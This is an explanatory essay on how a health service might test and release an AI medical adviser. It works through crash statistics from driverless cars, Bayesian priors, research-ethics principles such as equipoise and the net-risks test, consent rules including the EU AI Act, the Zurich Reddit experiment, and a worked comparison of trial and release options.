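| The rate is 20% lower than for humans, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

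The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe enough by test-driving alone before releasing them. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

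They also warned that their figures were optimistic because they treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed and known, when it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The baseline for an AI adviser also changes, since the chatbots that people already use keep improving.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since collected much of the evidence by carrying paying passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises how Waymo's studies became more detailed as mileage grew. At 7.1 million miles, researchers could show that Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark. At 56.7 million miles, they could compare eleven types of crash separately.

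By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is just below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which would be enough only if no fatal crashes had occurred. The comparison is also uncertain for some less common types of crash. Waymo counted 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against 13 expected for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance.

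Independent researchers have found a similar overall pattern. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the comparison rests on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles over the same period and in the same places. The larger human total adds little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 64 Waymo crashes.

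The results for individual cities are harder to interpret. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives IIHS's figures as 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more crashes than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's count of injury crashes shows reductions of 71% in Phoenix, 90% in San Francisco, and 84% in Austin, after 21 million miles there. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. But whether the cars looked safer in a particular city, and by how much, could depend heavily on which outcome was chosen.

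Waymo also combines results from different versions of its software, because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. The combined figure fairly describes the service's record so far, but it would not reveal a fault in a recent release. Waymo relies on separate safety checks before each release to catch such faults. A health service that pools results from several versions of an AI adviser would need such checks too.

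The cars have therefore driven enough miles to settle whether they reduce injuries, and serious injuries and deaths combined, but not yet deaths alone. The improvement was large, which made it much easier to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, about 19 times as many as showing a 20% reduction.

Good records also helped, because US regulators require companies to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. Health chatbots have far more users than driverless taxis have passengers, but without records of what happens to those users, researchers cannot tell whether the advice is safe, even from hundreds of millions of conversations.

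### Using evidence from before the trial

Bayesian analysis includes what was known before the trial, which the calculations so far mostly leave out. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the trial's results.

In the running example, the experts start by giving the good version a 70% chance and the bad version 30%, or odds of 7 to 3. A trial of 3,000 requests with no serious harms would multiply the odds on the good version by about 1,800. Each serious harm would divide those odds by six, because the bad version causes harm six times as often. The table shows the results for these experts and for a more sceptical group who start by giving the good version a 30% chance.

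| Serious harms in 3,000 requests | Chance of the good version, starting from 70% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 4 | 77% | 37% |
| 5 | 35% | 9% |
| 6 | 8% | 2% |

With two harms, both groups would be confident in the adviser, and with six, neither would. Four harms would count as a pass under the earlier rule, but would leave the experts only slightly more confident than when they started. The service would do better to report the exact number of harms than just "pass" or "fail".

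Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of requests a trial needs. A simple method is to count that evidence as harm-free requests that have already taken place. If the health service decides that its offline tests and a trial in another country together count as 2,000 harm-free requests, it needs 1,000 more to reach the 3,000 required for a limit of 10 per 10,000.

The objection is that the prior may then influence the result more than the trial data do. In the usual version of this method, a prior worth 2,000 harm-free requests implies only a 0.25% chance that the adviser causes 30 or more serious harms per 10,000, while the experts think the chance is 30%. The service would have made the trial two-thirds smaller by assuming that the danger it was meant to test for was very unlikely.

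The problem gets worse as the claim gets stronger. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants to show that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the person has to more or less believe it before the test starts.

A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If its four earlier systems all turned out to be safe, and the observer had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would give the fifth a five-in-six chance of being safe. Even that figure assumes the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone knows how to measure similarity for software.

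Ignorance can be expressed mathematically in several ways, so starting with no opinion still involves a choice that affects the result. After 3,000 harm-free requests, one standard "uninformative" prior gives an estimated harm rate of 3.3 per 10,000 and another gives 1.7. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this point to argue for using the information people actually have. It also warns that caution can backfire when people use an upper limit in a later decision as though it were the best estimate, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A health service that used the upper limit this way after 3,000 harm-free requests would treat the adviser as no better than the status quo, and might keep a system that harms more people.

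The offline tests provide little evidence about harm. The rough calculation from the NOHARM benchmark gave a range of 1.5 to 14.5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, which is too wide to justify a prior equivalent to thousands of harm-free requests.

The health service can reduce arguments about the prior by publishing it before the trial, along with the results that a sceptic's prior would give. If the trial then ends with four serious harms, optimists and sceptics will still disagree about the adviser, and only more requests could settle the matter.

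## When it is permissible to expose people to untested advice

When optimists and sceptics still disagree about an AI adviser, the health service has a reason to hold a live trial. Their disagreement also makes the trial permissible under equipoise, the most widely used principle in research ethics. Equipoise means that competent experts have an unresolved disagreement about which arm of a trial is better. Critics of the principle think it misunderstands what researchers owe participants, and prefer to assess directly how much risk participants face.

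The choice of principle matters in the running example because, on the experts' estimates, the adviser would probably reduce serious harms but would raise their expected rate. The current rate is 10 serious harms per 10,000 requests. The experts see a 70% chance that the adviser would halve it and a 30% chance that it would triple it, which makes the expected rate 12.5 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30). The adviser would reduce expected harm only if the chance of tripling were below 20%.

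### Equipoise

The lawyer Charles Fried introduced equipoise into research ethics in 1974. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) explains that, on Fried's view, a doctor may offer a patient a place in a randomised trial only if that doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. The idea is appealing because patients rely on their doctor's own judgement, and a doctor who prefers one treatment but lets it be assigned at random is withholding that judgement.

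Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that hardly any trial could meet this standard. Researchers propose a trial because early evidence looks promising, so they usually favour the new treatment before the first patient enrols. Even if they start with no preference, the first pair of results counts as much towards the final answer as the last, so it should shift their view just as much. Freedman cites a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, partly because the doctors running it already had a preference.

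Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise", which has two conditions. When the trial starts, the expert community must have no consensus about which arm is better, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that the result will settle the matter. A doctor may then have a strong preference, and may even want the new treatment for their own family, as long as colleagues they respect prefer the alternative. Freedman reasoned that people get a medical licence by showing that they have learned what the profession knows, not by being good at guessing, so a doctor's hunch creates no duty to act on it.

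Fried's standard rules out the health service's trial because doctors would already have a preference. Those who judge by the most likely outcome will prefer the adviser, while those who judge by expected harm will prefer the status quo.

Freedman's standard depends on how expert opinion is distributed. Suppose half the experts put the chance of the bad version at 10% and the other half put it at 50%. The first group expects 7.5 serious harms per 10,000 and favours the adviser, while the second expects 17.5 and opposes it. Because the experts disagree, the standard permits the trial. If every expert instead put the chance at 30%, the average estimate would be the same, but they would all expect the adviser to do more harm on average, so the standard would not permit the trial.

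*Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) defends equipoise by counting shared uncertainty as well as disagreement, so equipoise can exist when the evidence is too thin to judge either arm inferior. On that reading the trial passes in both cases. However, uncertainty about which arm is better doesn't limit how much worse the other might be. If the bad version caused 300 serious harms per 10,000 instead of 30, the experts would be just as unsure which version they had. They would presumably refuse the trial anyway because of the size of the risk.

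The trial of 3,000 requests meets Freedman's other condition fairly well. If the adviser is the good version, there is an 81% chance of two or fewer serious harms, which would convince even experts who initially gave it a 30% chance of being good. If it is the bad version, there is an 88% chance of six or more, which would convince experts who initially gave it a 70% chance of being good.

Equipoise can also disappear or return during a trial. In *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) discuss cancer trials that add new treatments for years while ordinary care improves. They suggest that ethics committees reassess equipoise each time an arm changes. An AI trial needs the same check when the developer replaces the model or the chatbots people already use get much better.

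### Why research may differ from treatment

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) that equipoise mistakenly combines two requirements. The first, which nobody disputes, is that a trial must address an open question. The second is that no participant should receive a treatment known to be inferior, and this does not follow from the first. For example, researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant beats a placebo, even though they know that existing antidepressants do. A trial against placebo would then answer an open question while giving some patients an inferior treatment.

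Miller and Brody also doubt that equipoise protects the doctor's duty to the patient. A double-blind trial requires treatments to be chosen at random and hidden from the doctor, which no good doctor would accept in ordinary care. They conclude that if such trials are ethical, researchers do not owe participants the same duties that doctors owe patients.

In their view, the purpose of research is to help future patients, and rules against exploitation limit what researchers may do to participants for that purpose. The question must be valuable and the design sound, the risks must not be excessive, and participants must understand and agree. These conditions apply however valuable the result would be. They defend studies in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, provided the infection clears up by itself or is fully treatable, and the researchers monitor the volunteers carefully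 and have their consent.

This view suits many AI advisers better than equipoise does. A company testing a debt adviser does not have a doctor's relationship with its users, and it is unclear which experts' disagreement would count. A health service is different because callers reasonably expect it to look after them.

The word "excessive" is the weak point. Heynemann and colleagues note that people will disagree about what counts as excessive, and that patients with a life-limiting illness may judge risk differently. The law gives little guidance here. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) observe that research regulations set no upper limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, although most review committees regard some risks as too high.

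### Component analysis and the net-risks test

Ethics committees need a procedure as well as a principle. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps of two such procedures, each from a different group.

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (not Franklin Miller, the critic of equipoise) proposed component analysis, in which an ethics committee examines each procedure in a study separately so that the benefits of one cannot excuse the risks of another. A procedure that might benefit participants directly must satisfy clinical equipoise, be consistent with competent care, and have risks that are reasonable given the possible benefits to those participants. For a procedure that only collects data, the committee asks whether the researchers have minimised the risks and whether the knowledge to be gained justifies them. If vulnerable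 people take part, the risks of such a procedure must be no more than slightly above minimal.

In the health service's trial, the adviser belongs in the first category, and a follow-up phone call or a search of hospital records belongs in the second. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* also applies the method outside medicine, for example to programmes with educational benefits, so it could cover an AI tutor or a debt adviser.

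Miller and Brody object that component analysis can lead to different judgments of the same risk. They compare a six-week trial of a new drug against placebo with a brain-imaging study that leaves people with depression untreated for six weeks. Participants in both studies go without proven treatment for the same length of time. Under component analysis, the imaging study could be allowed because it only collects data, but the drug trial would be rejected for lack of equipoise.

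The net-risks test, by David Wendler and Franklin Miller, drops the two categories. The committee first reduces every risk as far as sound science allows. It then asks whether each procedure's possible benefit to the participant makes up for its risk. Any risk that the benefit doesn't make up for is a net risk, which must be low and justified by the knowledge gained. Finally, the committee adds up the net risks of the whole study.

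The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes three sources of net risk, and the health service's trial could have all of them. A follow-up call takes up a patient's time and intrudes on their privacy for no medical benefit. The adviser may be worse than the available alternative. It may also weaken other care, for example if a reassured patient stops calling the nurse.

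Bernabe and colleagues criticise both procedures for combining tasks that should be separate. Someone has to identify the risks and then judge how much they matter before anyone can sensibly reduce them or decide on the trial. They think the study's sponsor should identify the risks, because it has the expertise, and the committee should judge them. They also suggest that committee members put explicit weights on each risk and benefit, mainly to show where they disagree. With an AI adviser, the developer knows the system best but also wants it approved, so the health service would be wise to get its 70% and 30% from people with no stake in the product.

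### The verdicts on the running example

The table assumes that every expert puts the chance of the bad version at 30%.

| Approach | What decides | Verdict on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fried's equipoise | Whether the doctor offering the trial has a preference | No, as almost any doctor would have one |
| Freedman's clinical equipoise | Whether experts lack a consensus and the trial would settle the matter | Yes if shared uncertainty is enough, no if experts must disagree |
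| Miller and Brody's non-exploitation | Whether the risk is excessive, the question valuable and the terms fair | Probably yes, for informed adults |
| Component analysis | Clinical equipoise, then whether participants' possible benefits justify their risks | Probably no, as participants can expect to lose slightly |
| Net-risks test | Whether the remaining risk is low and the knowledge worth it | Yes, if the service first reduces the risk |

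The net risk is 2.5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, or one in 4,000. Many informed adults might accept that risk to help improve a service they use. But if the adviser is the bad version, the extra risk is one in 500, and everyone in the adviser arm faces it at once.

The net-risks test seems the most useful of these approaches for AI advice, because it requires the service to improve the trial before anyone decides whether to allow it. Suppose a nurse phones everyone the adviser has told to stay at home, and this halves the harm done by the bad version, from 30 to 15 per 10,000. Even if the calls did not improve the good version, the expected rate would fall from 12.5 to 8, below the status quo, so participants could expect to gain. The objection from component analysis would no longer apply either. However, the trial would show only how safe the adviser is when a nurse checks its advice.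 To learn how it would do alone, the service would have to record how often the nurse overruled it.

### What participants need to know

All these approaches, except in special cases, also require consent. For the health service's trial, an honest explanation would include the following:

- A computer will decide at random whether you get the new AI adviser or the usual service.
- Experts think the adviser will probably prevent serious harm, but there is about a 30% chance that it will cause three times as much, or 30 cases in every 10,000 requests instead of 10.
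- You can ring the nurse line at any point, whatever the adviser tells you.
- You can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and you will still get the usual service.
- We will check your hospital records for a stated period afterwards.

Freedman adds that a doctor whose firm preference rests on more than a hunch may have to disclose it, while making clear that other experts disagree. Heynemann and colleagues want participants to know when equipoise itself is in dispute. They discuss "randomisation risk", the chance of being assigned to an arm that people already suspect is worse. Participants should also hear about any way to get the new treatment outside the trial. AI advice is easy to get outside a trial, since most people can open a chatbot on their phone.

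Accepting a company's terms of service is not informed consent to a trial. Someone who agreed two years ago that a company could use their data to "improve its products" did not learn that a trial would take place, what it would test or how it might hurt them. They also cannot refuse the trial without giving up the product.

AI researchers have been slow to adopt the ethical review and consent practices of medicine and psychology. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to examine papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected new data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethical review and about 18% reported consent. Some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, so the figures may understate what researchers actually did.

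### Article 61 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own consent rule for tests of AI in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the testing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the text. Participants must give consent freely and before they take part, after receiving concise and understandable information about:

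- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test and how long they will be in it
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without detriment and without giving a reason
- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's EU registration number and a contact for further information.

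The organiser must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. A recital, which explains the purpose of the rules, mentions an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. It also mentions extra safeguards for vulnerable groups, deletion of personal data after a participant withdraws, and a time limit on tests.

Article 61 has two gaps when applied to an AI adviser. Its list mentions inconvenience but not the risk of serious harm, so an organiser could cover every item without disclosing the 30% chance that the adviser triples that risk. The right to have a recommendation reversed suits a system that rejects loan applications, because the bank can reconsider, but nobody can undo the three days a patient spent at home with a heart attack. The article also applies only to high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, which may leave out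 a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their debts.

### When researchers may withhold the truth

Some experiments don't work if participants know everything about them. For example, people who know that some of the advice is deliberately wrong will check it more carefully than usual. Deception is easiest to defend when nobody will act on the advice, as in a role-play about imaginary symptoms, when the research question can't be answered without deception, and when the researchers explain everything at the end. In a live trial, the organisers can ask people to agree beforehand that they won't learn certain details until later, as patients in placebo trials do when they accept that their pill may contain no drug.

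Trials without any consent need a stronger justification. Under US rules, a committee can waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. This definition is hard to apply to people who are already in danger. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* discusses SUPPORT, a trial that compared two ranges of blood oxygen in premature babies. More babies died in the lower-range group. The parents had consented, but a dispute followed over how the researchers had defined and presented the risk.

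A trial comparing two popular chatbots could raise the same problem. People may already use both in daily life, but in the trial researchers decide who uses which, and one may turn out to be more dangerous.

The health service could not claim a waiver of consent for its trial, because a possible tripling of serious harm is more than minimal risk and the service can easily ask users before they start. People too ill or frightened to read the explanation should go straight to a nurse and stay out of the trial.

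### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly experimented on its members. Over several months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers had first used another model to guess the member's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

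The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The researchers apologised for the distress but defended the experiment. They argued that society needs to know whether AI can secretly change people's minds, that members would have behaved differently if they had known, and that a human had checked every comment for harmful content. Their defence has some merit. Anyone running a covert influence campaign can use the same methods without ethics approval, and laboratory volunteers know they are being studied. The members had also come to the forum to have their views challenged, so the risk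 to most of them was probably small.

But the researchers could have been less deceptive by asking the moderators for permission to announce that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, without saying which. Members would have been more suspicious, but equally suspicious of human and AI comments, so the researchers could still have compared the two. They also didn't need to invent a rape victim to find out whether AI arguments persuade people. In the end, the secrecy prevented the researchers from publishing the result that was supposed to justify it.

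Checking for equipoise would not have revealed any of these problems, because there was no treatment and no disagreement about which arm was better. A test based only on the size of the risk might not have revealed them either, because the members' main complaint was that somebody had used them without asking.

### People affected by someone else's advice

The forum's other readers were in the experiment too, since they read the same comments. Many AI advisers also affect people who never use them. A parent asks about a toddler's fever, a man with blackouts asks whether he can drive, and a woman in debt is told to pay the bank before she repays her sister. The toddler, the other road users and the sister have not agreed to take part, and the organisers may never find out who the road users and the sister are.

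A user's consent to a trial covers only the user. Researchers can't ask everyone else whom the advice might affect, and people routinely impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving to work. But the user's consent doesn't justify a risk to others that the user could not reasonably impose outside the trial. The *Ottawa Statement* requires reviewers to count effects on groups, health systems and society as well as on participants. Those effects would include longer waits in the emergency department if the adviser sends too many people there.

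Trial organisers can leave out questions that carry a high risk to others, such as fitness to drive, until there is better evidence. They can also record harm to third parties as carefully as harm to users, and compensate both on the same terms. A parent can give permission for a child, but the child has not chosen to take a risk for the sake of knowledge, so the limit on risk should be stricter. For children, a trial in which a nurse calls back is much easier to defend than one in which no nurse does.

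### Why people object to experiments

People may object to a trial even when they would accept either of the policies it compares. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes the abstract of Meyer and colleagues (2019), who ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. Participants often approved of introducing either of two untested policies for everyone, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better, even when they had no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

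Later work has qualified the finding. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it, which suggests that they object to that policy rather than to experimenting. *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, 2023) reported a failure to replicate the effect. Some people do seem to approve of both policies and still object to comparing them, but it would be unwise to assume that most of the public feels this way about any particular trial.

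The health service should therefore ask its own users what they think of the trial. If they object because one arm looks bad to them, it can improve that arm or explain why experts are unsure about it. If they dislike randomisation itself, it can point out that with a full launch, more people would be exposed and the service would learn less. Neither objection shows that the trial is wrong or justifies running it quietly. People who still object can decline to take part.

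### Who bears the risk

Even a trial with acceptable risks and proper consent can be unfair if the same people always bear the risks and others get the benefits. McKee thinks the danger is greater in AI research because technology companies have far more money, legal help and knowledge than the people they study. Some companies ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which may deter them from reporting a problem.

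The net-risks test can make this worse, because it compares the adviser with what people have now, so testing is easier to justify in regions that the health service treats worse. Suppose that in a poor region with few doctors, the same symptoms lead to 40 serious harms per 10,000 cases. Even the bad version of the adviser, which leads to 30, would be an improvement. A trial there would therefore pose no net risk, while the same trial in a well-served city would.

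Poor regions should not be excluded from trials. They may have the most to gain, and excluding them would leave them with the 40 harms. But if the same service runs both regions and could afford a nurse line in the poor one, it should not treat its own neglect as a fixed baseline. It should also include the city in the trial and promise the poor region that it can keep the adviser if the results are good.

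Testing in one place also creates a scientific problem. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved in the US, 93 of which had no reported evaluation at more than one site. They also warn that two tests with the same expected total harm can distribute it very differently, so a committee that sees only the total won't know who would bear the harm.

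Leaving vulnerable people out of a trial protects them only until it ends. Suppose the service excludes people over 80, who make 5% of requests, gets a good result and launches the adviser for everyone. In the first month, people over 80 would make about 500 requests, with no evidence of how the adviser performs for their age group and probably no nurse calling back. It would be safer to include them in the trial with extra protection, and to restrict the launch to the kinds of people the trial covered. People who cannot consent for themselves need a stricter limit on risk, but excluding them altogether would also expose them to untested advice after a general launch.

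### Recommendations for trials of clinical AI

The most specific recent guidance is *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (August 2026), by Nichol, Youssef and colleagues. Fourteen US experts in fields including medicine, AI, bioethics and patient advocacy agreed on nine recommendations after two surveys and a final meeting. The example was an AI tool that screens young people for diabetic eye disease without a specialist.

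| Recommendation | What it could mean for the health service |
|---|---|
| Be open about the training data | Compare the people in the data with the service's callers before enrolment |
| Assess bias before deployment | Decide in advance what difference between groups would stop the launch |
| Test in different settings | Include city and rural callers |
| Address health inequities first | Find out who cannot use the adviser or get to a clinic, and plan for them |
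| Involve those affected | Record how patients and nurses changed the design |
| Strengthen consent | Explain the AI's role and any later use of the data |
| Compare with existing care | Use the nurse line as a control, and count harms as well as correct answers |
| Check access to follow-up care | See whether people whom the adviser sends to a doctor get an appointment |
| Assess costs and access | Check whether costs move to patients or to overstretched hospitals |

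The list is a good guide to what a committee should ask for, but it does not cover how much risk is acceptable. The experts were evenly split on whether evaluating clinical AI differs significantly from evaluating other treatments, and most thought that equipoise raised no special difficulty. Their example was also simpler than a chatbot, because an eye scan does not depend on how patients describe their symptoms.

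Several of them worried that cheap AI could create a lower tier of care, where poorer patients get only the software while richer ones see a specialist. They also disagreed about finding disease in people who can't get treatment. Some saw little value in it, while others thought patients are better off knowing and that nobody will fix a shortage of treatment without evidence that it exists.

One expert asked what researchers should do if a child's scan shows disease and the family doesn't book an appointment. May they simply record that, or must they step in and make one? Any trial of AI advice will face this question. The health service would face it if the adviser told a man to go to hospital and, according to the records, he had not arrived. Phoning him changes the outcome the trial is meant to measure, but the service should phone him anyway and record that he had not gone before it called.

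## Weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of release

A committee may find the health service's trial permissible even if it isn't the best choice. The service could instead release the adviser to everyone straight away, or never release it. People can come to harm in all three cases. The harm from never releasing it is the easiest to overlook, because nobody records lack of access to a chatbot as the cause of a heart attack.

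### Waiting for proof of safety

According to the precautionary principle, people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing a serious harm. The idea has roots in German law. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to define the principle. Their statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

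That seems fair for AI advice, because the developer profits from a release and knows the system best. A service can also end a delay at any time, but a death is permanent. If the health service had to make a final decision today, caution would be right, because the adviser's expected rate of serious harm is 12.5 per 10,000 requests, compared with 10 under the status quo.

Critics call the precautionary principle vague because it doesn't settle how much proof is enough. They also call it self-cancelling because refusing a new technology can cause serious harm too. The AI adviser has a 70% chance of halving serious harms, so a strict reading of the principle seems to forbid both releasing it and withholding it from patients.

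Strict precaution is also impractical. A service that demands proof before it exposes anyone to the adviser will never release it, because offline tests can't show what callers will do with the advice.

### Releasing once the system beats the status quo

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, argued against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study of driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

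RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures RAND modeled. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, so sales start in 2040. Drivers then switch more quickly, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, because people die in ordinary crashes during the 20-year delay and the cars, which learn from driving, improve more slowly.

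Kalra's husband was running a driverless vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and reported that he had no influence on the work.

The argument is harder to apply to an AI adviser because its safety is unknown, whereas Kalra and Groves's model assumes a given level of safety for the cars on the day of release. They acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that level. If the health service released the adviser only once its expected harm was below that of the status quo, the experts' current estimates would lead it to delay release, even though the adviser is probably better.

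AI advisers don't automatically learn from use either. A car's sensors record its crashes, but if a chatbot tells a man to stay at home and he dies there, his death won't improve its later advice unless somebody records the outcome and the developer uses it.

Later experience also weakens Kalra and Groves's assumption that driverless cars could not plausibly become much safer quickly without widespread deployment. *Rise of the machines* (2026), the study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo's cars already crashed far less often than human drivers when they operated in only a handful of cities. A technology can apparently become fairly safe before it is widely deployed. This doesn't show that waiting was harmless, because Kalra and Groves's study was about deaths, and ordinary crashes have continued to kill people in the meantime.

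Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing cars that were barely better than people, because a crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry.

### Releasing a little in order to learn

The economic case for keeping options open goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). A landowner who keeps a forest can still clear it for farming later, but can't bring it back once it is cleared. If the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, that flexibility has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

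The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with numbers. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the forest has an even chance of being valuable, promising today to keep it for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230, because the owner can clear the forest if it turns out not to be valuable and get 140 instead of 60.

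Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the extra 40 as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. Postponing is worth something only because the owner will learn more while still able to act on it. According to the OECD chapter, there is no gain from delay if nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

The health service would learn very little by waiting alone, because it can't discover how callers respond to an AI adviser until some of them use it. A landowner, by contrast, can learn about a forest by waiting for botanists to survey it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls these learning by doing and learning by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits of a technology, while doing risks spreading a dangerous one irreversibly.

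Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how fast the technology can spread, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns, and when the developer gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The proof doesn't establish where the cap should be. For the adviser, a cap of 1,000 requests a month would allow some learning by doing while leaving nine-tenths of callers with the service they have now.

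A small trial is not always worth running. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. In the model, the pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the cost. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and measures profit, not injury, but a similar test applies to a health service. If the service would launch the AI adviser whatever the trial found, the trial would put people at risk for no benefit.

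### The running example over 24 months

The health service can compare its choices by counting how many serious harms each would add or prevent over the next two years, relative to the status quo. At 10,000 requests a month, the status quo leads to 10 serious harms a month. The good version of the adviser would lead to 5, so it would prevent 5 a month, or 120 over two years. The bad version would lead to 30, so it would add 20 a month, or 480 over two years.

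If the service releases the adviser to everyone and never withdraws it, the expected result is 0.3 × 480 − 0.7 × 120, or 60 extra harms. If it never releases the adviser, it causes no extra harms and prevents none.

Now suppose the service gives the adviser 1,000 requests a month for three months, and releases it for the remaining 21 months if it causes no more than four serious harms in the trial.

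- **During the trial**, the status quo would lead to 3 serious harms in 3,000 requests. The good version leads to 1.5, preventing 1.5, and the bad version leads to 9, adding 6.
- **After the trial**, the good version has a 98% chance of passing and would then prevent 105 harms, which makes about 103 on average.
- The bad version has a 5.5% chance of passing and would then add 420 harms, or about 23 on average.
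- **In total**, the good version prevents about 104.5 harms and the bad version adds about 29. The expected result is 0.7 × 104.5 - 0.3 × 29, or about 64 harms prevented.

The service could instead release the adviser to everyone, monitor the results and withdraw it if it turns out to be the bad version. The good version would prevent 120 harms, which adds 84 to the expected number prevented. The bad version would cause 20 additional harms for each month it stays in use, or 6 after allowing for its 30% probability.

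| Choice | If the adviser is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | No change | No change | No change |
| Release to everyone, never withdraw | 120 prevented | 480 added | 60 added |
| Release to everyone, withdraw a bad version after one month | 120 prevented | 20 added | 78 prevented |
| Release to everyone, withdraw a bad version after six months | 120 prevented | 120 added | 48 prevented |
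| Three-month trial, then release if it passes | 104.5 prevented | 29 added | 64 prevented |

The trial is therefore better than a monitored release if the service would take more than about three months to detect and withdraw a bad version, because 84 minus 6 per month is then less than 64.

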